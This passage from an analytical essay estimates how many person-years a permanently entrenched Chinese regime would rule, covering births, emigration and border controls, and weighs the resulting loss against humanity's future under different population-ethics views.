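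All of this is speculative, since no country has a life expectancy near 120. The calculation assumes that women would not have more children if they lived longer, which might be wrong if the treatment extended their childbearing years. The regime might also keep the treatment for its leaders, in which case the count would barely change.

### The range for China

The table combines these possibilities with the UN's medium scenario. After 2100 it uses the path described earlier, in which fertility is the same everywhere. It assumes that only China has the new technologies. The 20% increase in births matches the long-run estimate for Russia. Where births are halved or raised, they stay at that proportion of the original path throughout.

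| Assumption | Person-years, 2024–2100 (billions) | Cumulative share to 2100 | Cumulative share to 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 82 | 11.2% | 7% |
| Births halved from 2035 | 76 | 10.4% | 5% |
| Births 20% higher from 2035 | 85 | 11.6% | 7% |
| 17.5 million births a year from 2050 (speculative) | 97 | 12.9% | 15% |
| Lives 40 years longer from 2050 (speculative) | 102 | 13.6% | 9% |
| Both speculative changes | 117 | 15.2% | 20% |

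Policies of the kind governments have already tried would change China's total person-years up to 2100 by less than 10%. People born after 2035 account for about 14 billion of the 82 billion person-years, so even a regime that allowed no births after that date would rule for about 69 billion person-years. A range of 76 to 85 billion is therefore reasonable unless life extension or artificial wombs are used on a vast scale.

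Over longer periods, control of births matters far more than longer lifespans. A regime that produced 17.5 million children a year would more than double its share of humanity's person-years through 2300, while longer lives alone would raise that share by less than half.

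## Migration and closed borders

The number of people a regime rules also changes when people cross its border. Emigration differs from a fall in births because emigrants remain part of the world's population. Suppose a state has 100 million of the world's 1,000 million people. If low birth rates reduce its population by 50 million, it has 50 of 950 million, or 5.3%. If 50 million people emigrate instead, it has 50 of 1,000 million, or 5.0%.

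### What each departure removes

Someone who leaves for good removes their remaining years from the count, along with those of all their descendants. A childless 25-year-old who would have lived to 80 removes 55 person-years of their own. At China's current fertility (*R* = 0.48), they would also have about 0.9 descendants on average, who would live about 74 person-years in total, so the departure removes about 130 person-years in the long run. At *R* = 0.9 the figure would be about 775, and at replacement level it would have no limit. A 70-year-old who leaves removes about ten person-years.

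The UN Population Division describes some births as "lost to emigration" in countries such as Albania, Armenia and Jamaica, which many women of childbearing age have left.

For a whole country, the simplest model assumes that births equal deaths and that a fixed fraction *m* of the population leaves each year, net of arrivals. If the population starts at *P*₀, then after *t* years it is

*P*(*t*) = *P*₀e^(−*mt*),

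and the person-years over *T* years are

*P*₀(1 − e^(−*mT*))/*m*.

With net emigration of 0.5% a year, a state that would otherwise stay at 100 million people has 61 million after a century, 39% fewer. Its person-years over the century fall by only 21%, from 10 billion to 7.9 billion, because people who leave late in the century have already spent most of it under the regime.

| Net emigration a year | People after 100 years | Person-years over 100 years |
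|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | −2% | −1% |
| 0.1% | −10% | −5% |
| 0.5% | −39% | −21% |
| 1% | −63% | −37% |
| 2% | −86% | −57% |

The model assumes that emigrants are a cross-section of the population. In reality, most are young adults, so over long periods the loss is larger than the table shows. If the population is also shrinking for other reasons, each year's total is still multiplied by e^(−*mt*).

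### Autocracies that attract people

In the same model, net immigration of 0.5% a year leaves a state with 65% more people after a century and adds 30% to its person-years.

Some autocracies depend on immigration. Immigrants make up 76.7% of the population in Qatar and 74% in the United Arab Emirates, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Without net migration, the Emirates would have 10.2 million people in 2050. The UN's 2022 projection was 11.4 million. *The Impact of Migration on Future Population Change* (Buettner and Muenz, 2024) projected 14.1 million, assuming that the migration flows of the past three decades continue.

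Even the highest of these figures is only about 0.15% of the world's population, so the Gulf states hardly affect a global count. These states do show that people will move to an autocracy for work, and a large state that became rich through AI could attract many more. But if AI also did the work, the regime would have less reason to admit foreigners. The United Arab Emirates would lose about three quarters of its people if it sent its immigrants home.

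### The UN projections with and without migration

The UN's zero-migration scenario keeps the medium scenario's fertility and mortality rates but removes net movement between countries, which also changes the numbers of births and deaths. The UN Population Division calculates that without immigration the United States would have 13% fewer people in 2054 and 36% fewer in 2100. Its population would peak in the mid-2030s instead of growing until the end of the century.

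India, by contrast, would have slightly more people without migration. Buettner and Muenz compare the two scenarios in the UN's 2022 projections and find that India's population in 2050 would be 1,688 million without migration and 1,668 million with it, a difference of 1.2%.

China's net loss is smaller still. Worldometer's *China Population (LIVE)*, which republishes the UN's figures, lists a net outflow of 268,000 people in 2025 and about 200,000 a year from then until 2045. If 200,000 people a year left until 2100, the loss would be about

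0.2 million × 76² / 2 = 0.6 billion person-years.

This figure leaves out the emigrants' children, which makes it too low, and ignores deaths among the emigrants before 2100, which makes it too high.

The next table applies the same method to India. Germany's federal agency for civic education (bpb) gives India's net outflow as 390,000 people a year until 2060, and the same rate is assumed after that. The American figure comes from the UN's percentages.

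| Person-years, 2024–2100 (billions) | UN medium scenario | No net migration | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 82.4 | 83.0 | +0.7% |
| India | 121.6 | 122.7 | +0.9% |
| United States | 29.4 | 24.2 | −18% |

If an American regime stopped immigration, or if nobody wanted to move there, its share of the world's person-years would fall from 4.0% to 3.3%. A Chinese regime that sealed its borders would raise its share only slightly, from 11.2% to 11.3%.

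Migration barely affects China's total population because the outflow is only about 0.014% of the population a year, and deaths reduce the total far more. Net emigration accounted for 8% of the fall in population in 2025 and, on the UN's figures, will account for less than 3% by the early 2040s.

A small net flow can hide a lot of movement. *Measuring Global Migration Flows using Online Data* (2025) estimates that 2.04 million people moved out of China in 2019. Few people in China use Facebook, so the study counted the Facebook users who moved from China to 21 countries with official European statistics and scaled its figures up about elevenfold to match those statistics. That factor may not suit Chinese migrants to Asia or North America, so the estimate is rough. But the UN's series shows an average net loss of only about 92,000 a year in the late 2010s, so people returning or arriving must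 have offset most of the outflow.

Entrenchment could upset this balance even if nobody new decided to leave, because students and workers already abroad might stay once they learned the regime was permanent. If two million people left each year and nobody came in, China would lose nearly 6 billion person-years by 2100, about 7% of its total.

The UN's migration assumptions are also less reliable than its near-term figures for births and deaths. Its 2022 projections gave Pakistan, a country with heavy emigration, 366 million people in 2050, assuming that emigration would slow. Buettner and Muenz assumed that past migration flows would continue and got 324 million, which is 11% lower.

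### Closed borders after 2100

Most of the projections beyond 2100 leave out migration. The United Nations did so in its 2004 study "essentially as a default", because reasonable long-range assumptions are hard to make. This hardly affects the world total. Spears and colleagues note that dropping migration from the UN's medium scenario changes the world's population in 2100 by 12 million, or 0.12%.

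Assuming zero net migration is harmless in a projection for the world, but may not be in one for a single country. These projections already describe a regime with closed borders, or one whose arrivals and departures balance, as do the three paths for China's share up to 2300. Raftery and Ševčíková's projection is an exception because it treats migration as uncertain.

If fertility is the same everywhere after 2100 and nobody migrates, China's cumulative share to 2300 is 6.6%. With net emigration of 0.5% a year from 2100, it would be 5.6%. Emigration at that rate would have a larger effect on China's population in 2300, reducing it from about 222 million to about 82 million. At China's present rate of emigration, neither the cumulative share nor the 2300 population would change noticeably.

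### When people could leave and when they could not

East Germany is the clearest case of a government that closed an open route out of the country. About 2.7 million people left for the West between 1949 and August 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. Only about 600,000 left from then until the end of 1988, many of them with official permission. The yearly rate fell by about 90%.

The Soviet Union controlled departures mainly through permits. It let about 51,000 Jews emigrate in 1979, when relations with the United States were better, and fewer than 1,000 in 1984. Even the 1979 figure was only one in 5,000 of the Soviet population. Many people who were refused permits lost their jobs for applying.

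North Korea has gone furthest in closing its borders. About 34,000 North Koreans have reached South Korea since the peninsula was divided. Arrivals peaked at about 2,900 in 2009. They fell from just over 1,000 in 2019 to 63 in 2021, after the government sealed its borders in 2020 and added fences and guard posts along the Chinese frontier. These figures leave out North Koreans living in hiding in China, whose number nobody knows.

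Laws against leaving do not always work. Eritrea requires an exit visa and keeps many citizens in national service for years, yet UN officials estimated in the mid-2010s that about 5,000 people fled each month. That was almost 2% a year of a population of little more than three million. Eritrea's land borders are long, and its guards are poorly paid.

Recent departures from Cuba and Venezuela show how fast people can leave when a government lets them. Cuba ended its exit permit in 2013, but mass emigration came only after Nicaragua dropped its visa requirement for Cubans in late 2021, which opened a land route to the United States. By the official count, over a million of Cuba's 11 million people left in 2022 and 2023. Almost eight million Venezuelans now live abroad, and perhaps seven million of them left between 2015 and 2024.

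The last column of the table applies the emigration model to each rate, as if it had lasted for a century.

| | People who left | Yearly rate | Person-years lost over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, 1949–61 | 2.7 million | 1.2% | 42% |
| East Germany, 1961–88 | 0.6 million | 0.13% | 6% |
| Soviet Union, 1979 (Jews only) | 51,000 | 0.02% | 1% |
| North Korea, 2009 (arrivals in the South) | 2,900 | 0.01% | under 1% |
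| Eritrea, mid-2010s | 60,000 a year | 1.8% | 54% |
| Cuba, 2022–23 | 1 million | 5% | 80% |
| Venezuela, 2015–24 | 7 million | 2.5% | 63% |

The high rates are all unlikely to last that long, because the people most willing and able to leave go first and destination countries tighten their rules. Eritrea also has far more births than deaths, so its population can grow despite emigration. The low rates are easier to sustain, as in North Korea, which has kept its people in for more than 70 years.

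Where emigration rates were high, another country was also willing to let people in. West Germany treated East Germans as its own citizens. The United States gave Cubans an unusually easy path to residence, and Colombia offered Venezuelans ten-year permits in 2021. War caused the fastest departure of recent years. Our World in Data reports a net outflow from Ukraine of 5.7 million people in 2022, more than a tenth of the population, and the European Union gave the refugees immediate protection.

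Croatia may be a better guide to migration when exit and entry are both open and there is no crisis. It is a democracy, and its citizens can work anywhere in the European Union. Buettner and Muenz project that it will have 3.1 million people in 2050 if recent flows continue, and 3.4 million without migration. That is a loss of about 0.3% a year, which would remove about 14% of person-years over a century. At that rate, China would lose about 4.5 million people in the first year.

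### China's controls on leaving

China has shown that it can restrict travel quickly. During the pandemic it stopped issuing most passports for tourism and other "non-essential" trips. It issued 335,000 passports in the first half of 2021, about 2% of the number in the same period of 2019. It began issuing them normally again in January 2023.

Some limits on leaving China have stayed or spread. The authorities in Xinjiang recalled residents' passports in 2016. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that local governments across China were making growing numbers of schoolteachers and employees of state companies hand in their passports and ask permission to travel. *Trapped* (2023), by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, describes a widening use of exit bans against activists, their relatives and people in business disputes.

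These controls are far from a closed border. Chinese citizens make tens of millions of trips abroad each year, and nearly all the travelers return. In 2023, American officials recorded about 37,000 Chinese migrants at the Mexican border, roughly ten times as many as the year before but only about 0.003% of China's population.

China already uses AI to help decide who may cross its borders. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the Xinjiang police system that Sania and colleagues studied, produced lists of Xinjiang residents who had taken foreign citizenship or applied for papers at Chinese embassies. Bulletins from 2017, which journalists published in 2019, told police to stop some of these people at the border. Since 2024, travellers at some crossings in southern China have been able to pass through face-recognition gates without showing a document. The gates save travellers time, but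 a state could use the same technology to turn back anyone on a list.

AI could matter more for guarding open ground. In 1989 East Germany had about 47,000 border troops for roughly 1,550 kilometres of frontier with West Germany and West Berlin. At the same density, China would need about 670,000 for its 22,000 kilometres of land border. Cameras, drones and software that detects people on foot could reduce that number considerably. Machines also would not desert, whereas more than 2,000 East German guards did. There is little evidence yet of how well such systems work against people determined to leave. North Korea has kept departures very low with fences, soldiers and informers.

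### Whether departures weaken a regime

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a failing organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Easy exit tends to weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

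Cuba's government has repeatedly responded to unrest by letting people leave, and it stayed in power each time. About 125,000 people left from the port of Mariel in 1980, and about 35,000 left on rafts in 1994. Venezuela's government also stayed in power while a fifth or more of the population left. American forces, not emigration, removed President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

East Germany's collapse is the main evidence on the other side. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans began to leave through it. Others protested at home, some demanding to leave and some insisting they would stay. About 344,000 people moved to West Germany that year. Hirschman returned to the theory in a 1993 essay and concluded that exit and voice had strengthened each other, because the departures showed everyone how widespread the discontent was.

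Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) tested this by comparing emigration and protest across East German counties. Protest rose with emigration up to a point and then fell, which suggests that departures first signal discontent and then remove potential organisers. The finding resolves much of the dispute, although the evidence covers only a few months in one country.

Michael Miller and Margaret Peters cover many more cases in *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (2020), a study of autocracies over half a century. They use geography and economic conditions to estimate how many people would leave each country and where they would go, because actual emigration may partly result from a regime's instability. They find that autocracies are more likely to become democracies when their emigrants go mainly to democracies, and that rulers restrict emigration in response. Where people leave mainly for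 economic reasons, regimes tend to last longer and allow freer exit.

One reason may be that the money emigrants send home can ease discontent, though it can also pay for opposition. Abel Escribà-Folch, Covadonga Meseguer and Joseph Wright (2018) found that in opposition areas of eight African non-democracies, people who received money from abroad were more likely to protest than those who did not. They did not find this in areas that supported the government.

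The evidence suggests that emigration usually helps an autocracy when the emigrants are its likely opponents, and endangers it when they leave suddenly or keep close ties with a nearby democracy. Most of this applies to the years before the regime is entrenched. Once AI has made a regime practically impossible to remove, emigration can still reduce the number of people it rules but no longer threatens its survival.

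Alan Dowty's *Closed Borders* (1987) traces modern restrictions on leaving largely to the twentieth century, when governments began to claim the labour and loyalty of whole populations. East Germany built its wall partly because it was losing doctors, engineers and young workers. A regime with AI workers would have little need to stop such people from leaving, though it could still want to keep secrets in or regard every departure as an insult. An open border is therefore a real possibility, and the number of people it ruled would then depend mainly on whether other countries let people in.

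### How many people other countries would have to admit

If China's births equalled its deaths, net emigration of 0.69% a year would halve its population of 1,405 million in a century, since e^(−0.69) is about one half. Other countries would have to admit 9.7 million people in the first year and an average of 7 million a year over the century.

Halving the person-years is harder, because people must leave early enough to spend much of the century elsewhere. It would require 1.6% of the population to leave each year, which is 22 million people in the first year and an average of 11 million a year over the century. By the end, 1.1 billion people would have left and 285 million would remain.

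China's population is falling, so its person-years are concentrated in the next few decades. The UN scenario gives 82 billion person-years to 2100. Halving that through emigration would require about 2.5% of the population to leave each year, or 35 million people in the first year and an average of 13 million a year over the whole period.

These numbers far exceed present migration. Buettner and Muenz estimate that about 20 million people a year change their country of residence worldwide, before subtracting those who return. UN DESA's *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025) counts 304 million international migrants in 2024, up from 154 million in 1990, an average increase of 4.4 million a year. An outflow of 11 million from China alone would be two and a half times that annual increase.

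Even fewer places are available. In the UN projections that bpb cites, Canada gains 266,000 people a year, the United Kingdom 248,000, South Africa 166,000, Australia 156,000, Germany 148,000, Malaysia 138,000, Japan 119,000 and France 103,000. Together these eight countries gain about 1.3 million, and the United States gains roughly the same number. If all nine gave all these places to people from China, they would take in about 2.7 million a year.

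The next table uses the same rough method as before, with a constant number of people leaving each year. The world total stays at 734 billion person-years, because emigrants go on living elsewhere.

| Net emigration from China, 2024–2100 | Person-years under the regime (billions) | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 11.3% |
| 0.2 million a year (about the UN's assumption) | 82 | 11.2% |
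| 1 million a year | 80 | 10.9% |
| 2.7 million a year (every place in the nine countries) | 75 | 10.2% |
| 5.7 million a year (Ukraine's outflow of 2022, every year) | 67 | 9.1% |

Even if nine of the main destination countries admitted only Chinese emigrants for 76 years, the regime's share would fall by just one percentage point or so. A plausible opening of borders would lower it by less. The same 2.7 million places a year would make a much greater difference to a small state, and could empty Cuba in about four years.

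Politics limits migration more than physical capacity does. Qatar and the Emirates show that a society can function when three quarters of its people come from abroad, and the European Union took in millions of Ukrainians within months. But governments can also restrict entry quickly, as the United States did when it cut its refugee ceiling from 125,000 in the 2025 fiscal year to 7,500 in 2026. Countries that feared a powerful Chinese regime might admit more of its people out of sympathy, or fewer because they suspected spies. If AI reduced these countries' need for workers, one of the main reasons for admitting migrants would weaken.

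AI may also make these limits easier to enforce. The United States already has surveillance towers along the Mexican border that detect and track people automatically. In the late 2010s, the European Union funded trials of an automated lie detector for travellers. Someone trying to leave a permanent autocracy might have to get past two such systems, one on each side of the border.

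## From the number of people ruled to the size of the loss

Emigration, birth policy and longer lives all change how many person-years a regime rules, but person-years measure only how many people live under it and for how long. A year of ordinary work and family life under censorship counts the same as a year in a prison camp. To convert person-years into a loss, we need a loss weight, *w*, which is the part of a person-year's value that someone loses by living it under the regime.

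### The loss weight

Suppose a year of free life is worth 1 and a year under the regime is worth 1 − *w*. Then *N* person-years under the regime add up to a loss of *wN*.

If *w* is 0.2, 80 years under the regime are worth as much as 64 years of free life. That value might fit a government that bans opposition and censors the news but leaves most people's jobs, families and health alone. If *w* is 1, a year under the regime is worth nothing to the person who lives it, and a lifetime there is no better than a painless death at the start. If *w* is above 1, life under the regime is worse than no life at all. At 1.5, each year is as bad as half a free year is good, so one free year would make up for two under the regime.

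80,000 Hours suggests that stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or even worse, which implies a weight of 1 or more. This judgement concerns the most extreme kind of autocracy and draws on the atrocities of the last century, not on how people under such regimes rated their lives. A permanent regime that was authoritarian but not totalitarian would have a lower weight.

The weight is an average over very different lives. If nine tenths of the population have a weight of 0.1 and the other tenth, such as prisoners and persecuted minorities, have a weight of 2, the average is 0.29 and the smaller group bears more than two thirds of the loss. The weight also depends on how people would have lived without the regime. People who would have lived under an ordinary autocracy anyway lose less than people who would have become free.

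One way to estimate *w* is to ask people about trade-offs. Health economists ask how many years in full health someone would accept in place of ten years with an illness, and a researcher could ask how many years of freedom someone would accept in place of ten years under the regime. Another way is to use gambles, as Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* does to measure the value of whole futures. It asks whether a 50–50 gamble between the best achievable future and near-term extinction is better than getting some other future for certain. The same question can be asked about a single life. If someone prefers a 50–50 gamble between a free life and no life at all to a certain life under the regime, they put *w* above 0.5.

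Surveys of life satisfaction are easier to find but harder to convert into *w*, because the result depends on which score marks a life no better than none. Suppose people rate their lives at 6 out of 10 in a free country and at 5 under the regime. If that score is 0, *w* is about 0.17. If it is 3, *w* is about 0.33. People may also hide their views out of fear. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that over 90% of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50–70% did when the method concealed individual answers. The study measured political support rather than life satisfaction, but the gap is a reason to distrust answers to direct questions in an autocracy.

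In one of the worst historical cases, the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. Killing on that scale removes person-years from the count, so a murderous regime would look smaller and less harmful than a milder one. The loss should therefore include the years that victims would have lived, each at its full value of 1.

No past regime shows what *w* would be once everyone knew that the government could never fall. Hopelessness might raise it, but rulers who no longer feared revolt might relax their repression, which would lower it. A range from 0.2 to 1 is reasonable for an unspecified autocracy, with higher values for a totalitarian one.

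### People born under the regime and people never born

The weight covers people who live under the regime. A regime that changes the birth rate also changes how many people there are. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a loss when a person is never born, a question studied in the branch of moral philosophy called population ethics.

The total view adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, as Greaves explains. Suppose that *N* person-years take place under the regime, and that *M* more would have taken place without it. A free country would have produced a value of *N* + *M*, and the regime produces (1 − *w*)*N*, so the loss is

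*wN* + *M*.

Each missing person-year therefore counts in full, so it is a bigger loss than a year lived under the regime whenever *w* is below 1.

Person-affecting views give weight to how well people's lives go but none to creating additional happy people (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021, *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*). On these views, the missing people don't count toward the loss, which is then at most *wN*.

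Critical-level views are between the two. They add up wellbeing, but a new life improves the world only if it is better than some fixed standard. If that standard is worth *c* for each year of life, the loss is

*wN* + (1 − *c*)*M*.

When *c* = 0, this is the total view. The standard is usually set above the point at which a life is worth living for the person living it.

The views can diverge widely when a regime halves births. If a Chinese regime did this from 2035, it would rule about 97 billion person-years by 2300 instead of 136 billion, so 39 billion would be missing. The next table compares this regime with an equally harsh one that does not change births, using a critical level of 0.3. It assumes that *w* = 0.8, so each missing year would have been worth 0.2, and that the smaller population does not affect how well the people who do live fare.

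| View | Value of each missing year | Effect of halving births |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.2 | worse, by 7.8 billion free person-years |
| Person-affecting | not counted | neither better nor worse |
| Critical-level | −0.1 | better, by 3.9 billion free person-years |

The disagreement shrinks when *w* is above 1, because fewer births are then better on both the total and critical-level views. Many supporters of person-affecting views agree, since they think creating a miserable person is bad even though creating a happy one is not good.

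The main objection to the total view is that it implies a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. An autocracy could exploit it by producing more children. By the earlier estimate, a Chinese regime that produced 17.5 million children a year from 2050 would rule about two and a half times as many person-years by 2300 as it would without them. Even if each of those person-years were worth only half a free one, the regime would still be 25% better on the total view than a free China with today's low fertility.

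Person-affecting views face Parfit's non-identity problem. Who is born depends on which couples meet and when they conceive, and Greaves notes that even trivial actions can change this. Almost everyone born after the takeover of a whole country would never have existed without it, so they could not have lived freely instead. On a strict person-affecting view, they therefore lose nothing as long as their lives are worth living, and only the people already alive count. That would leave about 55 billion of the 136 billion person-years. Looser versions compare each new generation with the people who would have been born in its place, which brings the later person-years back into the loss but gives up the idea that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone.

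Critical-level views have the opposite problem. In the table, they imply that it is better to prevent the births of people who would be glad to be alive. They can also imply that adding one person in agony is better than adding many people whose lives are slightly good but below the critical level. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. There is also no agreed way to choose the level.

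None of these objections is decisive. The dispute matters much less for China until 2100 than for a regime in a country with a young population, or for one that lasts many centuries. People who are already alive would bear a large part of China's loss in that period, and all three views count them.

### How large humanity's future could be

To express the loss as a fraction, we divide it by the value of humanity's whole future, and estimates of that future differ enormously. Geruso and Spears find that if fertility settles at the level of a typical rich country, only 20 to 30 billion people will ever be born.

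In MacAskill's best-known illustration, ten billion people live on Earth at any time for 500 million years. That is 5 × 10¹⁸ person-years, or 5 × 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives as 50 quadrillion people. The 500 million years is meant to be a cautious figure. What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* cite an estimate that Earth will stay habitable for humans for about 1.3 billion years, but the brightening Sun could kill most plants or evaporate the oceans earlier.

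*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) starts from a shorter period of about a million years. The rarity of natural disasters and the lifespans of other mammal species suggest that humanity's natural lifespan is about that long. At 11 billion lives per century, that gives about 10¹⁴ lives. Greaves and colleagues reach the same number by giving humanity a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years.

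The larger totals depend on people leaving Earth. The Sun emits about two billion times the energy that sustains all life on Earth, so Newberry multiplies Earth's population by two billion and gets 20 quintillion (2 × 10¹⁹) lives per century. Over 2.5 billion years, that is about 10²⁷ lives. Applying the same reasoning to every star in the Milky Way gives 10³⁵ or 10³⁶. Digital people, meaning minds that run on computers and matter morally as much as humans do, would raise the totals further.

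| Future | Lives still to come |
|---|---|
| Earth, low fertility (Geruso and Spears) | 2–3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Earth for a million years (Newberry) | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth for 500 million years (MacAskill) | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Earth for a million years, with digital people (Newberry) | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System (Newberry) | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way (Newberry) | 10³⁵–10³⁶ |
| Reachable galaxies, with digital people (Newberry) | 10⁵⁴ |

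A national regime's share of the world's people can stay the same even if the future is bigger. If every country has the same fertility after 2100, China's share settles at about 4%. In MacAskill's future of ten billion people, that would be 400 million, and a regime that ruled them for all 500 million years would have 4% of a vast total. It makes sense to divide the few hundred million births expected in a shrinking China by the total for a world that never shrinks only if China declines while everyone else holds steady.

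The regime's durability matters far more in such a long future. A regime that ruled 400 million people and had a 0.1% chance of ending each year would account for about 400 billion expected person-years, however long humanity lasted. That is less than a ten-millionth of MacAskill's 5 × 10¹⁸. For the regime to account for a few per cent of that total, its chance of ending would have to be around one in a billion per year.

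### Thorstad's criticism of the large totals

Thorstad objects that such totals measure how many people a planet or galaxy could hold, not how many are likely to live there. People in rich countries could support far more children than they have, and there is no sign that they will fill the Earth to its limit. Settlers might also fill space slowly. If each new colony needed a thousand years to grow before it sent ships to the next star, humanity would spread at about 0.5% of the speed of light, a twentieth of the speed in one prominent model.

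The other problem is the risk of extinction. Thorstad calculates that a constant 20% risk per century reduces MacAskill's figure of 5 × 10¹⁶ lives to 4 × 10¹⁰. A 1% risk reduces it to about 10¹², and a 0.1% risk to about 10¹³. A 20% risk reduces the Milky Way total from 10³⁶ to 4 × 10²⁵.

These corrections are persuasive to anyone who is sure that the risk will stay high, but much weaker under uncertainty. Even a 1% chance that humanity makes itself safe and completes MacAskill's 500 million years contributes 5 × 10¹⁴ expected lives, more than ten thousand times the figure for a constant 20% risk. Newberry similarly argues that an early disaster can take away at most the million years we might otherwise expect, while lasting safety could add hundreds of millions. The debate is then about whether such safety is plausible, which Thorstad doubts.

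The size of the total future population matters less for a regime's share of it than for the value of preventing extinction. A risk of extinction slightly increases China's share, because it gives more weight to the near future, when China has most of its people.

### Digital people and space settlement

A country's share of today's population is a reasonable first guess at its share of the future population, because future people will descend from people alive today. This guess would not work for digital people, because one mind could be copied a million times in an afternoon. Their number would depend on chips, electricity and the decisions of whoever owned the computers.

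Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects perhaps hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. The estimate counts AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, whether or not they have any experiences, so a digital mind in this sense may not be a digital person.

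A country's share of these minds may depend on what they are used for. In the forecast's most likely case, most are virtual friends, assistants and game characters, and their number is limited by the number of humans who want their company. A populous state might then have many of them. But the scenarios with the largest totals mostly involve participants in simulations and replacements for office workers, and Shiller notes that their number need not depend on how many humans there are. A small country with enough computing power could run more of them than China.

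Energy would limit the number of digital minds only at a very high level. Newberry estimates that 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could power 140 trillion of them if each used 12 watts, roughly as much as a human brain. That is about 17,000 for every human alive today. If that many existed, a regime's share of all minds would have almost nothing to do with how many humans it ruled.

Counting everyone within reach of a government's orders would still work for digital people, since a state can seize the computers on its territory. But digital people could move abroad as quickly as a file, and a regime might keep copies of its own subjects on servers in friendly countries. Their loss weight could also be far above 1. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* warns that the power to copy minds and control everything they experience could make authoritarian rule last a very long time.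 A ruler with that power could also prevent digital people from escaping through death.

Space settlement also breaks the link between the number of people ruled and the size of the loss. Whoever settles the Solar System first, or writes the rules for dividing it, may decide who lives there for millions of years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a race for resources beyond Earth among the challenges that advanced AI could bring. It argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, so the race might begin early in the regime's life. Rockets, factories and AI would matter much more than population, so the United States, with 4% of the world's people, could plausibly end up with most of what lies beyond Earth or none of it.

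Thorstad adds that digital populations designed to value expansion would be much more likely than humans to approach the largest population space can support. If so, the most populous futures may contain few biological people, and the government that shapes the first digital settlers could matter more than one that rules a billion humans.

### A full account for China

For an Earth-bound future without digital people, the pieces now fit together. The middle version of the account makes the following choices.

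The regime becomes entrenched at the start of 2035 and rules the mainland, Hong Kong and Macao. In the UN's medium scenario, the mainland has 67 billion person-years from then until 2100. If fertility is the same everywhere after 2100 and nobody migrates, it has another 69 billion by 2300. Hong Kong and Macao add nearly 1 billion, bringing the total to 137 billion. If the regime has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, the expected total is about 125 billion.

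The whole world has 2,214 billion person-years over the same period, so the regime's expected share is 5.7%. With a loss weight of 0.5, the loss is

0.5 × 125 / 2,214 = 2.8% of the value of humanity's future until 2300.

In absolute terms this is about 63 billion free person-years, or the full value of almost 800 million 80-year lives. The calculation treats every year lived outside the regime as a free year worth 1. Many people outside the regime will live under other autocracies or in poverty, so the true fraction is probably somewhat higher.

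The table changes one choice at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. "Low" and "high" refer to the resulting fraction.

| Choice | Low | Middle | High | Loss, from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weight | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1% to 5.7% |
| End of the count | none | 2300 | 2100 | 2.2% to 5.1% |
| Regime's yearly chance of ending | 1% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.6% to 3.1% |
| China's fertility after 2100 | stays lower | same as elsewhere | alone returns to replacement | 2.4% to 3.1% |
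| Start | 2050 | 2035 | 2027 | 2.6% to 3.0% |
| Territory | mainland | with Hong Kong and Macao | with Taiwan too | 2.8% to 2.9% |

The loss weight changes the result most, by a factor of five. A weight of 1.5, for a totalitarian regime, would give a loss of 8.5%. The demographic choices that take the most work to estimate have much smaller effects. The loss is about 0.3% with all six choices at their low values and about 11% with all six at their high values.

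Ending the count at 2100 rather than later makes the loss a larger fraction of the person-years counted, because China's share of the world's population is largest this century. It also makes the absolute loss smaller, at about 33 billion person-years.

The account also assumes that the regime leaves births unchanged. If a permanent regime halved births from 2035, the loss on the total view would be over a quarter larger than if it left them unchanged, because the years of life lost through those missing births count in full.

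A strict person-affecting view changes the fraction more, since it counts only people alive in 2035 in both the numerator and the denominator. China would have about 15% of those people. They are older than average, so they would have roughly 14% of the total remaining years of life. At a loss weight of 0.5, the loss would be about 7%. The choice of moral view can therefore matter as much as doubling the loss weight.

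These differences look small if people settle space. Suppose other countries fill the Solar System while the regime stays on Earth. Its 125 billion person-years equal fewer than 2 billion lives, out of Newberry's 10²⁷, so its share is practically zero. If the regime controlled a fifth of the settled Solar System for as long as anyone lived there, the loss would be 10% at a weight of 0.5. If it controlled everything, the loss would be 50% at the same weight, though it would no longer be a national regime. The regime's share of resources beyond Earth would then affect the result far more than the loss weight would.

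### Whether the loss is drastic

On the most common reading, a loss of 3% or even 11% of humanity's future is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The research group Convergence Analysis cites Ord's view that even an existential catastrophe short of extinction leaves hardly any of humanity's potential intact. The group calls smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes" and says they can still be important.

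Greaves leaves the threshold open but suggests 90% of the future's expected value, and says 50% would also be reasonable. With the middle account's share of 5.7%, the loss would reach 50% only if the loss weight were almost 9. Each year lived under the regime would then have to be bad enough to cancel out nearly eight free years elsewhere, and hardly anyone would say this of an ordinary autocracy.

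There are three main ways to reach the opposite answer, and the simplest is to set a lower threshold. "Drastically" has no fixed numerical meaning, and someone might reasonably call the permanent loss of a tenth of humanity's future drastic. In the Earth-bound account, the loss reaches a tenth if the weight is 1 and the count stops at 2100, but a count that short is a poor measure of a permanent loss.

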